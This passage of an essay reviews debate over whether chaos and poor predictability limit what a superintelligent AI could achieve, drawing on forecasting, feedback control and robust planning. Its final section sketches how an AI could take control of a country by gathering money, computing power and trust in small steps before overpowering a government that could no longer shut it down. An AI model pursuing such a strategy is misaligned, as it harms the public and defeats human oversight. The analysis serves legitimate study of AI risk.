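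Researchers have not settled whether trained people are close to the limit. In forecasting, AI systems have so far only matched the best of them. For persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only attempts to make people act against their own interests. They point out that participants in existing tests give up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus donated to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes both this prediction and the one about forecasting.

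The third step also assumes that people's own AI tools are about as good as the system they face. That is reasonable if everyone can buy the same models, but not if one company or government has a much better one.

Most of the replies dispute the inference that a small lead in prediction gives little power. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also imply, wrongly, that humans can't achieve much in a chaotic world.

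### A small edge, used many times

In a contest, an agent only has to predict better than its rivals. Suppose a trader bets on events that the market prices at 50%, and picks the right side 55% of the time. Its forecasts have an R² of just 0.01. It stakes 10% of its wealth on each bet at even odds, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. The expected growth in the logarithm of its wealth is

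0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5% a bet. Over 1,000 independent bets, the typical result is growth of roughly 150-fold. The trader has about a 31% chance of being behind after 100 bets, but only a 6% chance after 1,000. A trader with no edge who staked money in the same way would typically lose more than 99% of it.

Much larger edges may be possible. The lowest estimate in Astral Codex Ten is that the best possible AI would give an average forecast of 54% for events that a market priced at 50% and that later happened. A well-calibrated AI would have that average if it gave half of all events priced at 50% a 64% chance and the other half 36%. It would win 64% of its bets by backing the likelier side. With the same 10% stake, 100 bets would typically multiply its wealth tenfold, even though its forecasts would remove only 8% of the market's squared error.

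An agent may have an edge even if it is less accurate than the market overall. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the prices on heavily traded prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with those prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the system must have contributed something the market had missed.

Three things can stop such an edge from compounding. If all the bets depend on the same event, 1,000 of them are no safer than one. Stakes may also be capped. A trader who starts with $1,000 and can never bet more than $100 gains $10 a bet on average, so 1,000 bets multiply the trader's money by about 11 instead of 150. Finally, other traders' bets move the price. Once it has gone from 50% to 55%, a trader who is right 55% of the time makes nothing.

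The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. To match that growth, the AI in the example above would need about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%. Both founders have products to sell, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

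Even if the stories are true, they don't show that the AI systems predict better than the best people. A person may need hours to find and analyse a mispriced market, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. Speed therefore matters in at least one area where Narayanan and Kapoor consider only accuracy. The Kalshi trader said he could not repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

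Small edges can add up outside markets too. Suppose an AI's messages raise each undecided voter's chance of supporting a candidate from 50% to 51%. If half the voters receive the messages, knowing who received them would predict individual votes with an R² of only about 0.0001. But if a million voters receive them, the candidate gains 10,000 votes on average, while independent random variation in their votes would typically change the total by only about 500. But the other side can also send messages, and a scandal can shift all the voters at once.

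### Acting, observing and correcting

An agent that can correct its course needs much less foresight. A thermostat can't predict the weather or how many people will enter a room, but it keeps the room near 20°C by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off. Engineers call this feedback control.

Feedback also works in unstable systems. In Heninger's pinball example, an error grows fivefold with each bounce, so nobody could predict an unaided ball for long. Suppose a device could nudge the ball after every bounce and cancel 90% of the error. An error of 1 mm would shrink to 0.1 mm. By the next bounce it would have grown to 0.5 mm, and by the one after that it would be 0.25 mm. The ball would stay close to its intended path, with small deviations caused by errors in the measurements and nudges.

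Delay makes the task much harder. If the device acts after every bounce, it has to cancel more than 80% of the error. If it acts after every second bounce, it has to cancel more than 96%, and after every tenth, all but about one part in ten million. A long reply to Heninger concludes more generally that fast control, good prediction and strong interventions can partly replace one another. Fusion reactors, for example, use very fast but not very sophisticated control systems to contain extremely chaotic plasma.

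Skilled pinball players avoid most of the chaos. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Another participant in that discussion quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger's calculation about bouncing balls is therefore compatible with very high scores. A comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly argues that a capable AI planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

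Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied when near-term forecasts can replace long-range ones. In their model, a decision-maker tries to keep a policy, such as a tax rate, close to a target that changes unpredictably. New forecasts arrive in every period. If changing the policy carries no penalty, forecasts of the next period are enough, because every distant period eventually becomes the next one.

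Long-range forecasts become useful when sudden policy changes are costly, because a decision-maker who foresees the need for a change can make it gradually. In Millner and Heyen's model, the cost of a change grows with the square of its size, so moving the policy ten points at once costs ten times as much as moving it one point in each of ten periods. Even so, they found that near-term accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy when adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large. But the model leaves out irreversible mistakes and assumes that nothing reacts to the decision-maker.

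### Plans for many futures

Planners can also look for a plan that works in many possible futures, instead of trying to predict which one will happen. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find which conditions make it fail, and revise it.

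They applied this to a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan, which had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan failed, with costs at least 20% above the original estimate. These failures occurred only when three conditions coincided: less rain, less rainwater reaching the underground reserves, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30 without better forecasts.

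The method can also help when the uncertainty is political. In 2007, the US Congress was debating renewing a programme that supported terrorism insurance. Its cost to taxpayers depended partly on how much future Congresses would pay uninsured owners after a large attack, and nobody could predict those payments. Government analysts had assumed no such payments and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues tried every level of payment from 0% to 100% and found that the programme saved taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions.

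These results depend on the simulations, and the 200 futures do not show how likely a plan is to fail. A plan can pass every test and still fail because of something the analysts left out.

### Where correction fails

Some decisions allow only one attempt. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary of Millner and Heyen's work, gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops two months after planting if the weather turns out badly. A surprise attack is a more extreme case, because a failed attempt warns the enemy and may provoke retaliation.

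The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of prediction. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If any failure ends the plan, it succeeds 11% of the time. If the agent can try each step up to three times, and the attempts are independent, the plan succeeds 92% of the time.

Feedback can also arrive too late. Johansson's lecture slides for *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* calculate that balancing a one-metre rod requires a response within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At the rate the slides give, a small tilt grows about 90-fold in a second, so someone who looked at the rod only once a second would drop it, however well they understood the physics.

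Social feedback is often slow for reasons that intelligence can't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on learning about drugs or economic policy, which requires experiments on people.

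Opponents can also hide or falsify the feedback. A government that has discovered a plot may pretend it hasn't, so that the plotters continue with a plan that has already failed.

### Making outcomes easier to predict

An agent may be able to change a system instead of predicting it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally moves chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The reply to Heninger adds that someone who needed a high pinball score could steer the ball with magnets or reprogram the machine.

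Another option is to limit the harm an unpredictable event can do. Nobody can say months ahead where a hurricane will strike, but a government can reduce the damage by ending insurance subsidies for houses on the coast.

According to the same reply, controlling an unstable system gives an agent power because small pushes have large effects. This helps only if the agent can tell what a push will do. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane in one place or prevent one in another, someone who doesn't know which will happen gains nothing by releasing it.

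Shaping outcomes also requires some power to begin with. Salganik and Watts could reverse the song rankings in Music Lab because they owned the website, and even then the false rankings lost some of their effect over time. This reply therefore explains better how a powerful agent could keep or extend its power than how a weak one could become powerful.

### Knowing who will win

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict either player's moves. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can be confident that a friend will get them to the airport without knowing which way the friend will turn at each junction. Both predictions depend on knowing what someone wants and that they are good at getting it.

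Unpredictable moves are therefore not evidence that the result is unpredictable. A person could have good reason to expect a superintelligence to win a contest without knowing how it would win. But people expect Kasparov to win because of a long record of games against similar opponents, and nobody has such a record for contests between a superintelligence and human governments.

Chess also involves almost no chance. Where chance plays a large part, a stronger player's advantage may show only over many rounds. Suppose the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each round, and the side that wins the most rounds wins the contest.

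| Number of independent rounds | Chance that the stronger side wins the contest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky's reasoning applies well to a contest of many small rounds, such as years of competition between two companies, but poorly to one decided by a single battle. A weaker opponent can sometimes limit the stronger side's chances of winning by choosing at random, as in matching pennies.

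Resources matter as well as skill. The computer that first beat the world chess champion, in 1997, would have lost if it had started one pawn down. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns and still win, though a large enough handicap would presumably defeat them too. Someone in the pinball discussion argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. Another participant replies that people who don't worry about AI catastrophes are trying to give AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

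### Which goals require foresight

Low predictability does little to stop an agent from achieving goals it can pursue through many separate attempts, with quick feedback and failures it can recover from. Examples include making money across hundreds of markets, keeping a factory supplied, and moving a party's average vote by a point. Low predictability also matters little when many different outcomes would satisfy the agent. A record company that wants one hit a year can release fifty songs and promote whichever starts to spread.

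Unpredictability is a strong obstacle if the agent has to bring about one particular outcome at the first attempt. This makes it hard to turn a chosen song by an unknown band into a hit, to win a war with a single surprise attack, or to write a constitution whose faults will appear only after fifty years, when nobody can amend it. Opponents who hide their plans or act at random make such goals even harder to achieve.

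Taking control of a country would probably involve goals of both kinds. An AI could acquire money, computing power and people's trust through thousands of small steps, correcting most of its mistakes along the way. Limits on prediction would do little to prevent this. Openly overpowering a government that still had an army and could shut down the AI's computers would be much riskier, unless the earlier steps had left the government too weak to respond.
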